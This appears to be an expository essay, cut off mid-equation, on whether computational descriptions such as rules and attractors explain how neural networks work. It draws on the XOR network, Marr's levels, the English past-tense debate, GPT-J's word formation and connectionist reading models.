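# Do computational descriptions close the gap between neural networks and theories of what they do?

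## The gap between a network and a theory of what it computes

A connectionist network, or artificial neural network, is a system of simple numerical units joined by weighted connections. Psychologists built such networks in the 1980s as models of perception, memory and language, and the language models behind today's chatbots are very large networks of the same kind. Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate its output for a given input, but this doesn't explain how the network performs its task. A researcher can watch a network add two numbers, have all its weights, and still not know what method it uses to find the sum. The analysis gap is the distance between a description of a network's units and weights and a theory of how it performs its task.

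One proposal is that this gap arises because a network's mechanisms produce emergent behaviour, which people can describe in computational terms. A computational description uses functions, rules, symbols or algorithms instead of units and weights. If the proposal is right, the theory and the description in units and weights are two accounts of the same system.

The gap appeared when researchers stopped choosing a network's weights and let a learning procedure find them. When the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts connected simple units in 1943 to calculate "and", "or" and "not", they knew what each unit was for because they had designed the network themselves.

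### A network small enough to read

Every unit has an activation, usually a number between 0 and 1, and every connection has a positive or negative weight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the standard calculation, in which one unit's influence on another is its activation times the weight of the connection between them, and a unit's net input is the sum of the influences on it. An activation function then turns the net input into the unit's activation. The simplest is a step function, which sets the activation to 1 if the net input exceeds a threshold and to 0 otherwise.

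A simple network has two input units, p and q, and one output unit, with a hidden layer of two units, A and B, between the inputs and the output. A weights each input by 1 and has a threshold of 0.5. B uses the same weights but has a threshold of 1.5. The output unit weights A by 1 and B by −1, and has a threshold of 0.5.

| p | q | Net input to A and to B | A | B | Net input to output | Output |
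|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, a function that logicians call exclusive or. The network needs its hidden units to compute this function. If the inputs fed the output directly, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $\theta$, the first row of the table would require $\theta \ge 0$, and the middle rows would require $w_1 > \theta$ and $w_2 > \theta$. Then $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \ge \theta$, so the output would also be 1 in the last row, where it should be 0. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limitation famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

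Six weights and three thresholds specify the whole network, and one sentence can state a theory of it. Unit A detects that at least one input is on, unit B detects that both are, and the output is on when A is on and B is off.

A different set of weights gives the same table, so nobody could tell the two networks apart from their inputs and outputs alone. In this network, the first hidden unit has a weight of 1 from p and −1 from q, the second has −1 from p and 1 from q, both have a weight of 1 to the output, and every threshold is 0.5. The first hidden unit fires when p is on and q is off, the second fires when q is on and p is off, and the output fires when either hidden unit does.

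### Learning, and what it does to the hidden units

In most networks a training program sets the weights. Under a method called the delta rule, the program presents an input, compares the activation of each output unit with the desired value, and changes each weight by

$$\Delta w = \text{learning rate} \times (\text{desired} - \text{actual}) \times \text{input activation}.$$

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and an input unit is at 1. If the output is 0 but should be 1, the weight from that input rises by 0.1. Weights from inactive inputs do not change. Frank Rosenblatt proved that this procedure finds suitable weights for a network without hidden units whenever such weights exist, but none exist for exclusive or. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986, extends the rule to hidden layers by working out how much each hidden unit contributed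 to the total error and adjusting the weights that lead into it.

The training examples specify inputs and outputs, but nothing in this procedure specifies what a hidden unit should compute. Smolensky (1988), in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, wrote that the network itself "decides" what its hidden units will compute (the quotation marks are his).

The result is usually a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit helps code many items. Suppose three hidden units respond to "cat" with activations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, to "boy" with 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, and to "ran" with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6. No unit stands for "cat", and the third unit is active for all three words. The information is in the geometry of the patterns. If each pattern is a point in three-dimensional space, "cat" lies about 0.14 from "boy" and about 1.0 from "ran". Analysts used this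 kind of geometry to interpret the networks that Jeffrey Elman trained around 1990 to predict the next word of a sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nouns clustered apart from verbs in the space of hidden activations, and that "boy" lay closer to "cat" than to "ball".

The same article adds that networks which start from different random weights often end up dividing this space in similar ways, even though their weights have little in common. I would be cautious about treating this as a general law, but it is a decent reason to look for a theory at a less detailed level than the weights.

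Elman's networks were recurrent, which means that they fed their own activations back in. At each step the network copied its hidden layer into a set of context units, which served as extra input at the next step, so the hidden state after the fifth word still held some information about the first four. A transformer instead converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, in proportions that the network computes from the lists, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the list at each position. Every layer adds its results to the running list, and the final list yields a probability for each possible next token. A large language model is typically a transformer with billions of weights whose main training task is to predict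 the next token.

### Marr's three levels

Most arguments about the gap borrow their vocabulary from David Marr, a vision neuroscientist who in 1982 distinguished three levels for analysing an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system does and why. A cash register, for example, adds because the total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the till, and addition has that property. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows. It might use decimal digits, start from the right and carry. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) also places the choice between Arabic, Roman and binary numerals at this level. The implementation level covers the register's cogs or transistors.

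People tend to forget that a theory of what a network computes should also explain why it computes that. Bechtel and Shagrir give the example of a brainstem circuit that converts signals for the eye's velocity into signals for its position. The circuit performs mathematical integration because position is the integral of velocity. Someone who had a complete wiring diagram but knew nothing about eyes wouldn't know that reason. So part of any theory of a network may be about things outside the network.

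Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's scheme to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. They note that the training objective is one of the few things developers understand well about these systems. They report work by McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common string, even on tasks where frequency should not matter. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. This explanation is at Marr's computational level. McCoy and colleagues did not need the model's weights to reach it, and it does not explain how GPT-4 counts.

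"Computational description" is a broader term than Marr's "computational level". "The register adds" and "the register carries from right to left" are both computational descriptions, but only the first belongs to Marr's computational level. Zenon Pylyshyn's names for the levels, "semantic", "syntactic" and "physical", avoid this ambiguity. The essay *Marr's Three Levels* lists them, then argues that the whole scheme is promising but misleading.

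Networks don't fit this scheme neatly because, as Ku and colleagues observe, they blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels. An engineer can move the carrying procedure from cogs to transistors without changing any of its steps. In the exclusive-or network, however, the weight of −1 from B is both a step in the method (cancel the answer if both inputs are on) and part of the machine that carries out that step. The network has no separate program to extract, so an explanation of a network may have to cover the method and the machine together.

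### Where emergence comes in

The gap is trivial for the exclusive-or network. But a network with 100 inputs fully connected to 100 outputs already has 10,000 weights, and an analyst can readily describe a trained network of that size in two ways. The first is to give its architecture and learning rule, which it shares with countless networks that do something else. The second is to list its weights, from which one can calculate its behaviour one multiplication at a time. A theory of how the network does its task would have to be more specific than the first description and less detailed than the second.

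The idea that computation appears at that intermediate level goes back at least to the physicist John Hopfield's 1982 paper "Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities". Hopfield's network stores patterns in the connections among its units and recovers a whole pattern from a fragment, though no single unit performs the retrieval. Flusberg and McClelland (2014) give a simple example of the same ability in *Connectionism and the Emergence of Mind*. In a network of 100 interconnected units, a certain event activates a dozen. If the weights between active units grow each time the event recurs, activating a few of the dozen eventually becomes enough to reactivate the rest.

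In Hopfield's case there is a proof to go with the picture. If the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ equals the weight back, no unit connects to itself and the thresholds are zero, then the quantity

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j,$$

where $s_i$ is the state of unit $i$, never rises when a single unit updates. The network therefore has to settle, and it works as a memory to the extent that learning has put the stored patterns at low points of $E$. The high-level description follows from the low-level one, and the mathematics shows why.

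Donald Broadbent's *A question of levels* (1985) commented on a model by James McClelland and David Rumelhart in which memories were distributed over a network. According to Rumelhart and McClelland, Broadbent granted that memories are probably distributed but denied that psychological evidence could bear on the matter, since distribution concerns only the implementation level and psychological theory properly concerns only the computational one. Their reply, *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (1985), argued that he was wrong on both counts. Its first point was that their model belongs to "a third level", which by elimination is the algorithmic level in Marr's scheme.

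If Broadbent was right, the gap between a network and a theory is like the gap between a mechanical calculator's cogs and its rule for carrying, and psychologists can leave it to engineers. If Rumelhart and McClelland were right, the network is itself a theory of how people remember, and it competes with theories that use rules and symbols. But Marr's definition of an algorithm poses a problem for their reply, because an algorithm in his sense can be written down as steps over representations, and a trained network does not come with those steps written down.

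*Emergentism, Connectionism and Language Learning* (Ellis, 1998) argues that simple learning mechanisms, exposed to a rich social environment full of speech, are enough to produce complex representations of language. The linguist and psychologist Nick Ellis is sometimes credited with proposing that emergence accounts for the gap between a network and a theory of what it computes, but his paper is about how people acquire language, and it uses connectionist models as tools for exploring that process. He writes that the models operate in a "rule-like (but not rule-governed)" way. He accepts grammarians' descriptions as accurate, but objects that linguists treat them as explanations when they are what needs explaining. He compares the rules of grammar to the principles of geology, which summarise changes in the earth's crust but do not cause them.

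Ellis never mentions an "analysis gap" or claims that a computational description closes one. If anything, his geology comparison suggests the opposite, because he treats the rules as patterns "in need of explanations" and looks for the explanation in the history of learning. I think the comparison also assumes too quickly that the rules have no location in the network, just as a principle of geology has no location in the rock. A variable in an algorithm might correspond to a particular set of activations, and a researcher can test this by changing those activations and seeing what happens.

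The emergence at issue is weak emergence, in which the parts produce a higher-level pattern that is not a property of any one part but could in principle be derived from them. Ellis's traffic example fits this definition. Queues at a red light tend to be about equally long in every lane because of what individual drivers do, although no regulation requires it. Ellis also quotes the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who held in 1925 that nobody could predict emergent relations before they appear. Artificial networks give this stronger idea little support, since a computer derives the behaviour of the whole network from its parts every time it runs one. Marr's levels do not help here either. Bechtel and Shagrir stress that his are levels of analysis, which are different perspectives on one mechanism, whereas emergence relates a whole to its parts.

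A model of reading shows how a network can behave as if it followed rules that it doesn't contain. People identify a letter faster in a pronounceable non-word such as FLIG than in a random string such as FXZQ. As Flusberg and McClelland explain, the interactive activation model that McClelland and Rumelhart published in 1981 does the same without any rules of English spelling. It has units for line features, for letters in each of four positions and for 1,179 four-letter words. FLIG partly activates the units for FLAG, FLIP and FLOG, which send activation back to F, so F becomes active sooner. Spelling rules describe the model's behaviour only up to a point. It also shows an advantage for letters in unpronounceable strings such as FLNG, which shares three letters with several real words, and people showed the same advantage when Rumelhart and McClelland tested them in 1982. "Letters benefit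 from resemblance to known words" is a better description than any spelling rule, and it is still much more abstract than a list of weights.

The proposal contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the gap exists because a network's behaviour emerges from its mechanisms, and the second is that a computational description closes the gap. The first could be true and the second false if some network's behaviour follows from its weights but has no summary much shorter than the weights themselves. A computational description can also close a gap that emergence did not cause. For example, the machine code of a payroll program is about as opaque to a reader as a weight matrix until the programmer provides the source code. Evidence that a network's behaviour is emergent, which is fairly easy to find, therefore gives very little support to the claim that a computational description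 closes the gap.

### Three views of the relation

On the implementation view, a network that succeeds at symbolic tasks is hardware for an exact symbol system. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued for this view in 1988 from what they called the systematicity of thought. Anyone who can think that the angry jay chased the cat, for example, can also think that the angry cat chased the jay. They held that the only available explanation is that the mind builds sentence-like representations from reusable parts, and that a network could match this only by implementing such a system. The symbolic description would then be the real theory, and the units and weights would be engineering details. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed connectionists do without structured representations, when many had tried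 to build them into networks, so on their reading the dispute must mainly be about something else.

On the approximation view, symbolic descriptions are only roughly true of networks, and the exact laws are numerical. Flusberg and McClelland accordingly call schemas and syntactic rules "higher level, approximate descriptions" of what a network does. Rumelhart and McClelland, in a passage Ellis quotes, similarly said that the behaviour of their English past tense model may conform approximately to a system of rules, but that an account of its fine structure has to refer to the network. The view has the testable consequence that where a rule fails, it should fail in an orderly way that can be explained numerically, as the spelling rule does at FLNG.

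The elimination view holds that network theories replace symbolic descriptions. Its best-known defenders, the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland, expect a science in which thoughts are points in a space of neural activity and trains of thought are paths through it. Daniel Dennett agrees with them about the machinery but would keep the old vocabulary because it is useful. A person playing against a chess computer does better to treat it as an opponent with plans than to trace its circuits, even though an engineer with unlimited time could predict its moves more accurately from the circuits. Robert McCauley objected to the elimination view that sciences rarely discard a high-level theory in favour of a lower-level one. A fair answer, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that points and paths are themselves a high-level description that leaves out most neural detail. The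 Churchlands therefore also propose describing networks at a higher level than their weights.

### Five tests

The right view may vary from network to network, so it makes sense to test particular descriptions of particular networks. The most obvious test is whether the network gives the outputs that the description implies, including on inputs that weren't used to develop the description. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the network uses the method described, because different methods can produce the same outputs. For example, "at least one input but not both" and "one input without the other, in either order" describe different methods, but both fit all four rows of the exclusive-or table.

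The two small networks can be distinguished by intervention, which means changing a network's internal state to test whether the output changes as a description predicts. When both inputs are 1, forcing the second hidden unit to 0 changes the output of the network that uses A and B from 0 to 1, because A is still on and nothing now cancels it. The other network's output stays the same because its second hidden unit was already 0. Researchers do the same in language models with activation patching, which replaces activations at a chosen place. Causal abstraction formalizes this idea by requiring interventions on an algorithm's variables to match interventions on the network states assigned to them.

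A description can pass both tests and still account for very little of a network's behaviour or internal activity. The share it accounts for is its coverage. With a step function, the exclusive-or description accounts for everything. If the step is replaced with a smooth curve, as backpropagation requires, the output might be 0.93 in one row and 0.88 in another, and the description would not explain the difference. In a language model, a correct account of how it adds two-digit numbers would leave nearly all of its behaviour unexplained.

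A description is unique if no rival passes the same tests equally well. "The inputs differ" and "the number of active inputs is odd" are the same function when there are two inputs, and no experiment on this network could favour either. In a larger network with three inputs, the two descriptions would give different answers for some inputs.

The last test is whether the description implies a fact about the network that nobody had noticed before. The FLNG result has this form, but the prediction came from the interactive activation model itself. A computational description passes only if the prediction follows from the description, without running the network.

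## English past tense: rules as a description of a network without rules

Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but about 180 are irregular ("sing", "sang"; "go", "went"). Children start with a few past tenses, most of them irregular, and usually get them right. Later they begin to say "comed" or "wented" where they used to say "came" or "went", and they can form the past tense of an invented verb such as "rick", which they can't have heard before. Psychologists took this as fairly strong evidence that the child has acquired a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) described a network that goes through much the same stages but contains no rules.

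### How the network converts a verb

The network takes the sounds of a verb stem and produces the sounds of its past tense. A layer of units has no order, so the units themselves have to represent the order of the sounds. Rumelhart and McClelland did this with triples, each consisting of a sound and its two neighbours. If # marks the edge of a word, "kill" becomes #ki, kil and il#, and "killed" becomes #ki, kil, ild and ld#. Using one unit per triple would have required far too many units and connections. With 35 distinct sounds there are 35³ = 42,875 triples, even without word edges, and about two billion connections from input to output.

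They therefore broke each sound into four phonetic features. The "m" in "come", for example, is an interrupted consonant, nasal, voiced and made at the front of the mouth. Each unit stands for a triple of features, such as "vowel, then voiced sound, then end of word". They dropped redundant triples, reducing the number from 1,210 to 460. Each sequence of three sounds turns on 16 units, plus a fixed random selection of similar units that helps the network generalise. The 460 input units connect to 460 output units through 211,600 adjustable weights, with no hidden layer.

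An output unit comes on with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{net input} - \theta)/T}},$$

where $\theta$ is the unit's threshold and $T$ controls how random the response is. The training program applies the delta rule with a learning rate of 1. It also lowers the threshold by 1 when a unit is off and should be on, and raises it by 1 in the opposite case.

The output unit for "voiced sound, then stop consonant, then end of word" should be on for "killed", which ends in "ld". If it stays off, the program strengthens its connections from all the active inputs, including the one for "vowel, then voiced sound, then end of word". That input is also active for "pull" and "call", so learning "killed" helps the network produce "pulled" and "called".

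The same input is active for "come". But "came" ends in "m", so the output unit should stay off, and the connection that helps with "killed" pushes the network towards "comed". To get "came" right, the network needs negative weights from other features of "come" that are strong enough to cancel this. It also has to replace all three sound triples in the word, because each contains the vowel, whereas with "kill" it can keep two of the three.

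The active output units rarely spell out a word exactly, so a second procedure scores candidate words by how many active units each one accounts for. For most of the results, the researchers supplied the candidates, which for "give" were "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". They estimated that allowing a free choice among strings of sounds throughout training would have taken over three years of computer time, so they did this only for new verbs at the end.

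### Few verbs, then many

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten passes. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran 190 more passes through all 420. The share of regular verbs therefore jumped from 20% to 80% at the eleventh pass.

By the tenth pass the network did well on the eight common irregular verbs. From about the 11th pass to the 30th, forms like "comed" and "camed" were together stronger, on average, than the correct forms of these verbs. The correct forms then slowly recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

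A toy network with eight inputs and eight outputs shows why a network that has learned an exception can later apply the rule to it by mistake. Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The only exception among the 18 possible patterns is 1-4-7, which stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on this exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, after which it got each output unit right about 90% of the time. They then trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten passes, it applied the rule to the exception too, and it needed several hundred passes to get nearly everything right.

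Hand-picked weights show how a rule and an exception can share the same connections. Suppose output unit 7 has a threshold of 0 and receives a weight of +3 from input 8, −3 from input 7, and +2 from each of inputs 1 and 4. When input 7 is on, the net input is −3 if neither 1 nor 4 is on, −1 if one of them is, and +1 if both are. The output therefore comes on for 1-4-7 and stays off for every regular pattern that contains 7. No single weight stores the exception, because inputs 1 and 4 also send +2 in regular patterns, where it doesn't change the output.

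The final test used 86 rarer verbs that the network had never seen. The network set over 90% of the output units correctly, and almost 85% for the irregular verbs, but a word can still be wrong when most of its units are right. When the output could be any word, Rumelhart and McClelland counted every word with a strength above 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1) as a response. The results for the 72 regular verbs were as follows.

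| Responses above 0.2 | Verbs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 | |
| The correct form and at least one other | 12 | "mail": "mailed", "membled" |
| Only wrong forms | 6 | "slip": "slept" |
| None | 6 | "jump" |

Of the 14 irregular verbs, the network correctly left "bid" unchanged and produced both "weeped" and "wept" for "weep", and both "clinged" and "clung" for "cling". It mostly added a regular ending to the others.

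### A rule that describes but does not act

Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that rules can describe the network's performance even though its mechanism contains no explicit rules. They used an example from the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. A rule can describe the regular shape of a honeycomb, but the shape comes from the forces that balls of wax exert on each other, and the wax contains no statement of the rule.

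The rule "add -ed" describes the network only approximately. It predicts the network's only response for 48 of the 72 new regular verbs, which is decent coverage for such a short rule. Many of the misses follow other patterns in the training verbs. The network gave "slept" for "slip" and "sept" for "sip", which resemble "sleep" and "slept", and it sometimes left "kid" and "guard" unchanged, as English does with "hit" and "bid". A mechanism that works by similarity would produce errors like these, unlike a single rule for all verbs, but neither explains why the network gave "membled" for "mail".

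Unlike honeycombs, people can learn the rule that describes them. In *Interactive Effects of Explicit Emergent Structure*, French and Thomas (2015) ask what happens when a speaker who already forms past tenses correctly also learns "add -ed" as an explicit rule. They argue that the speaker then has a separate encoding of the rule, which can affect later behaviour. While teaching his son to read, one of them noticed that a vowel before a consonant and a final "e" is usually long, as in "bite". From then on, the rule came to mind whenever he met an exception such as "give" or "gone", and slowed him slightly.

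This is one man's self-report, without measured reading times, but the effect is plausible. It limits the honeycomb comparison to speakers who haven't learned the rule and to networks like the one from 1986, which couldn't be given a stated rule. It doesn't show that the rule influenced his reading before he noticed it. French and Thomas attribute the new effect to the explicit encoding, which was added to the pronunciation skill he already had.

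### What Pinker and Prince objected to

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince wrote a book-length critique of the model, *On Language and Connectionism*. They praised the model for making precise predictions but argued that it was wrong about both adults and children. Some of their objections concern design choices that could be changed in another network, while others apply much more widely.

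The coding scheme is the easiest part of the network to criticize. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight), which contain the same set of sound triples, so the network could not tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" sound alike but have no triples in common. The scheme also makes reversing a word, such as turning "pit" into "tip", as easy to learn as copying it, though no known language marks a tense by reversal. These are serious faults in a theory of how people represent sounds, but a network that reads sounds in order does not need triples.

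The learning curve has a similar problem, because performance on irregular verbs dips after the sudden addition of 334 regular ones. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that their training schedule exaggerated the change, but pointed out that children's vocabularies also grow explosively. Pinker and Prince called this explanation of the children's stages "demonstrably incorrect", and argued from transcripts that the share of regular verbs in children's speech does not jump when errors like "comed" begin. Their objection undermines the model's account of how children learn the past tense, but the network's ability to store regular and irregular patterns in the same weights doesn't depend on the schedule.

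Pinker and Prince also judged the results for new verbs less generously than Rumelhart and McClelland, who stressed that the correct form passed the threshold for 60 of the 66 regular verbs that produced any response. Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures in 72, because they included verbs with no response and verbs where a wrong form also passed. Both counts are consistent with the table. Even by the most lenient count, the network failed on 12 of the 72 verbs, or 17%, after about 200 passes through its training set, which is poor for an adult speaker. Rumelhart and McClelland instead compared it with young children, who gave regular past tenses for only 51% of invented verbs in a 1958 study by Jean Berko.

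Pinker and Prince attribute these failures to the network's lack of a variable. The rule "stem plus -ed" has one, the stem, which can be any verb, whatever it sounds like. The network only has connections from particular sound features, so it can fail to produce an answer for a verb with an unfamiliar combination of features, as it did for "jump" and "pump". The same explanation applies to any network that only links features to features. A network with hidden layers could in principle develop internal states that act as a variable, but researchers would have to look inside it to find out whether it had.

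They also argued that rules explain why the same sound changes recur across English. The regular past tense ending sounds like "t" in "ripped", "d" in "rubbed" and "id" in "pitted". In their account, speakers add a basic "d" to the stem, insert a vowel if the stem's last consonant is too similar to "d", and otherwise make the "d" voiceless after a voiceless consonant. Much the same adjustments appear in plurals ("hawks", "dogs", "hoses"), possessives and adjectives such as "hooked" and "one-handed". A network trained only on past tenses has to learn them from scratch and cannot be used to explain why they recur elsewhere. The objection applies to any network that learns one such task in isolation, but has little bearing on a network trained on the whole language.

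A network that receives only the sounds of verbs also cannot handle all homophones. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung", so it cannot get both right. Ellis (1996), in *Analyzing Language Sequence in the Sequence of Language Acquisition*, replied that the network simply needs information about meaning. He cited a 1991 model by Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach that added units for meaning and quickly learned "rang" for the bell and "ringed" for surrounding something.

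That answers the charge that networks cannot distinguish words with the same sound. But Pinker and Prince had a stronger example in verbs made from nouns, which take the regular ending even when they sound like irregular verbs. A baseball player "flied out", and someone "grandstanded" to a crowd. The ending depends on how the verb was formed, and meaning alone is an unreliable guide to that. A network would have to receive this information or infer it, and adding a few meaning units does not show that it can.

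Pinker and Prince later denied claiming that such networks cannot learn the past tense rule in principle. They were asking which theory is true of people. In a reply to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Prince and Pinker (1988) argued that simple networks make interesting predictions, some of them false, whereas more general networks can compute anything but explain nothing without the rules "they happen to implement". This claim about general networks is the implementation view. It assumes that a successful general network implements those rules, which someone has to check because the network might succeed by another method.

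### Better networks, and a closer look at the fit

The two sides disagreed mainly about regular verbs. Pinker and Prince agreed that people memorise irregular verbs, and that resemblance within families such as "blow", "grow" and "throw" helps the memory. According to McClelland and Patterson, a symbolic rule predicts that children acquire the regular past tense suddenly and that neither the sound nor the meaning of a verb affects it. They concluded from their review that acquisition is gradual and that both have an effect, as network models predict. However, McClelland helped create the original model, and a less strict theory of rules could accommodate some of these findings. Reviewing the debate after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won.

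In 2018, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell returned to the question with a type of network developed for translation. One recurrent network reads the stem one sound at a time and another writes the past tense the same way, so the design doesn't need the triples. They trained it on most of a set of about 4,000 English verbs and tested it on the rest. It got about 99% of the unseen regular verbs right, but under a third of the unseen irregular ones. The low score on irregular verbs counts less against the network than it might seem to, because a person who had never heard "went" could not work it out from "go" either. Strange outputs like "membled" were therefore a weakness of the 1986 design, not of networks in general.

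Kirov and Cotterell also compared their network's responses to invented verbs with people's. Asked for the past tense of "rife", for example, most people would say "rifed", but some would say "rofe". The network's responses correlated moderately with people's. The correlation was higher than for an older program by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes, which learns many rules of varying generality and scores each by how reliably it works.

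Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater checked this result in *Are We There Yet?* (2019) by training the same network repeatedly from different random starting weights. The correlation varied considerably between runs. They then treated each run as one participant in an experiment and combined the responses, but the combined fit was weaker than that of Albright and Hayes's rule-based program. Other training methods did not change the conclusion. A network can therefore give nearly perfect answers for real regular verbs and still be a doubtful model of how people extend the pattern. A good match from one trained network is also weak evidence, because another with the same design and data may match much less well.

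### Rule or analogy in a language model

Regular verbs reveal little about whether a system applies a rule or copies similar verbs, because both methods give the same answer if nearly every similar verb takes "-ed". In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), Valentin Hofmann, Leonie Weissweiler and colleagues therefore studied a less regular part of English, the formation of nouns from adjectives. Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" ("available", "availability") and those in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfish", "selfishness"). Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary between the two, as in "passivity" and "abrasiveness".

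They studied GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public, and asked it to choose between the two endings for 200 invented adjectives such as "friquish" and "cormasive". They also fitted two much simpler models to words from the same training text. One was Albright and Hayes's rule learner. The other works by analogy, storing the known adjectives and comparing each new one with all of them. In its general form, the probability that such a model gives to "-ity" for a new adjective $x$ is

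$$P(\text{-ity} \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{-ity}} e^{-d(x,j)/s}}{\sum_{\text{all } j} e^{-d(x,j)/s}},$$

where $d(x,j)$ is the difference in form between $x$ and a stored adjective $j$, and $s$ sets how quickly the influence of a stored word fades as that difference grows.

The two simple models predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for the regular classes, but the analogical model did much better for the variable ones. GPT-J's responses to real adjectives also depended on how often the individual words occurred in its training text, even where the ending was completely regular. If the model simply applied a rule to every "-able" adjective, "availability" would not benefit from being common.

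"Add -ity after -able" therefore accurately describes what GPT-J does with those adjectives, but probably not how it does it. Similarly, a rule fitted most of the past tense network's answers in 1986, but "slept" for "slip" suggested another mechanism. The analogical account of GPT-J beat one particular rule learner, but only on one kind of word formation in a fairly small model from 2021, and the evidence comes entirely from GPT-J's outputs and training text. Hofmann and colleagues did not find the stored examples inside the network or change its internal states to test whether its choices would change as the analogical model predicts.

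## Learning categories: from a working simulation to an exact theory

A network could form every English past tense correctly without explaining how people do it. McCloskey (1991) argued in *Networks and Theories* that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help researchers develop theories. One network he criticized, published by Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland in 1989, reads English words aloud and reproduces many facts about how easily people read different kinds of words. He objected that the network was too complex for anyone to understand how it did this, so building it had not improved anyone's understanding of reading.

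In 1998 the psychologist Christopher Green made a similar complaint and asked what the theoretical terms of a network model are. In a rule-based model of the past tense, "stem" and "ending" are theoretical terms, and each stands for something in the language. In networks Green found only units and connections. He said these are numerous and largely optional, and mostly stand for nothing in particular. He concluded that a network model could be a serious theory only as a literal model of the brain, and that modellers should use only principles that hold for real neurons.

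Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replied that scientists, not models, put forward theories, and that they state them in terms of what a network does as a whole. One such term is "attractor", a pattern of activity that a network settles into from many similar patterns, as Hopfield's network does when it completes a memory. Goldsmith's example is David Plaut and Tim Shallice's study of a network that reads words by way of their meanings. When damaged, the network makes the same mixture of errors as people with deep dyslexia, who confuse words that look alike and words with related meanings. Plaut and Shallice varied the number of units, their layout and the training procedure, and the mixture of errors hardly changed. All the versions had attractors for familiar word meanings.

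An explanation in terms of attractors is much shorter than a list of weights, and other researchers can use it to see which details they can ignore. But if every version had attractors, the comparison can't show that the errors depend on them. Showing that would require either a network without attractors or a proof.

### An equation for reading aloud

"Mint" and "gave" follow the usual pronunciation rules of English, while "pint" and "have" do not. Readers can also pronounce invented words such as "rint". Dual-route theories explain this with two mechanisms, a set of rules for regular and invented words and a memory for exceptions. The 1989 network instead uses the same weights for every word, connecting letter units to sound units through one hidden layer, without separate rules or a memory for exceptions. But it read invented words much worse than people do, and critics suggested that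 it had learned only the memory mechanism.

In *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (1996), Plaut, McClelland and colleagues replaced the earlier network's coding scheme, which was similar to the triples in the past tense model, with units for letters, letter groups and single speech sounds. The new network learned all 2,972 training words that have only one pronunciation. On three lists of invented words, it gave the regular pronunciation for 98%, 72% and 85%, compared with 94%, 78% and 89% for people. To check whether the network had split into two mechanisms, the researchers removed hidden units and measured the damage. Units that mattered for many exception words tended to matter for many invented words too (a correlation of 0.25), whereas a split would have produced a negative correlation.

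Andrews, in *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us*, had already questioned where the improvement came from in a 1993 version that combined the new coding with attractors. Its designers seemed to credit the attractors. Andrews thought the coding might explain all of the improvement, because units for letters and sounds already divide words into the parts that pronunciation rules refer to. The 1996 network read invented words well without attractors, which supports her suspicion. So some of what a symbolic theory would have to explain was already in the design before training began.

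Plaut and colleagues rejected McCloskey's conclusion but agreed that connectionists needed to state their principles more explicitly. They took a well-known pattern in reading times as their test. People read common words faster than rare ones, and words that agree with similarly spelled words ("dust") faster than exceptions ("give"), but each advantage shrinks when the other is large. For a network without hidden units, they derived the state of output unit $j$ when the network reads a test word $t$:

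$$s_j^{[t]} = \sigma\Big(\varepsilon \sum_p F^{[p]}\, s_j^{[p]}\, O^{[pt]}\Big).$$

Here $F^{[p]}$ is how often training word $p$ occurred, $s_j^{[p]}$ is the unit's correct state for that word (+1 or −1), $O^{[pt]}$ is the overlap in spelling between words $p$ and $t$, $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1.

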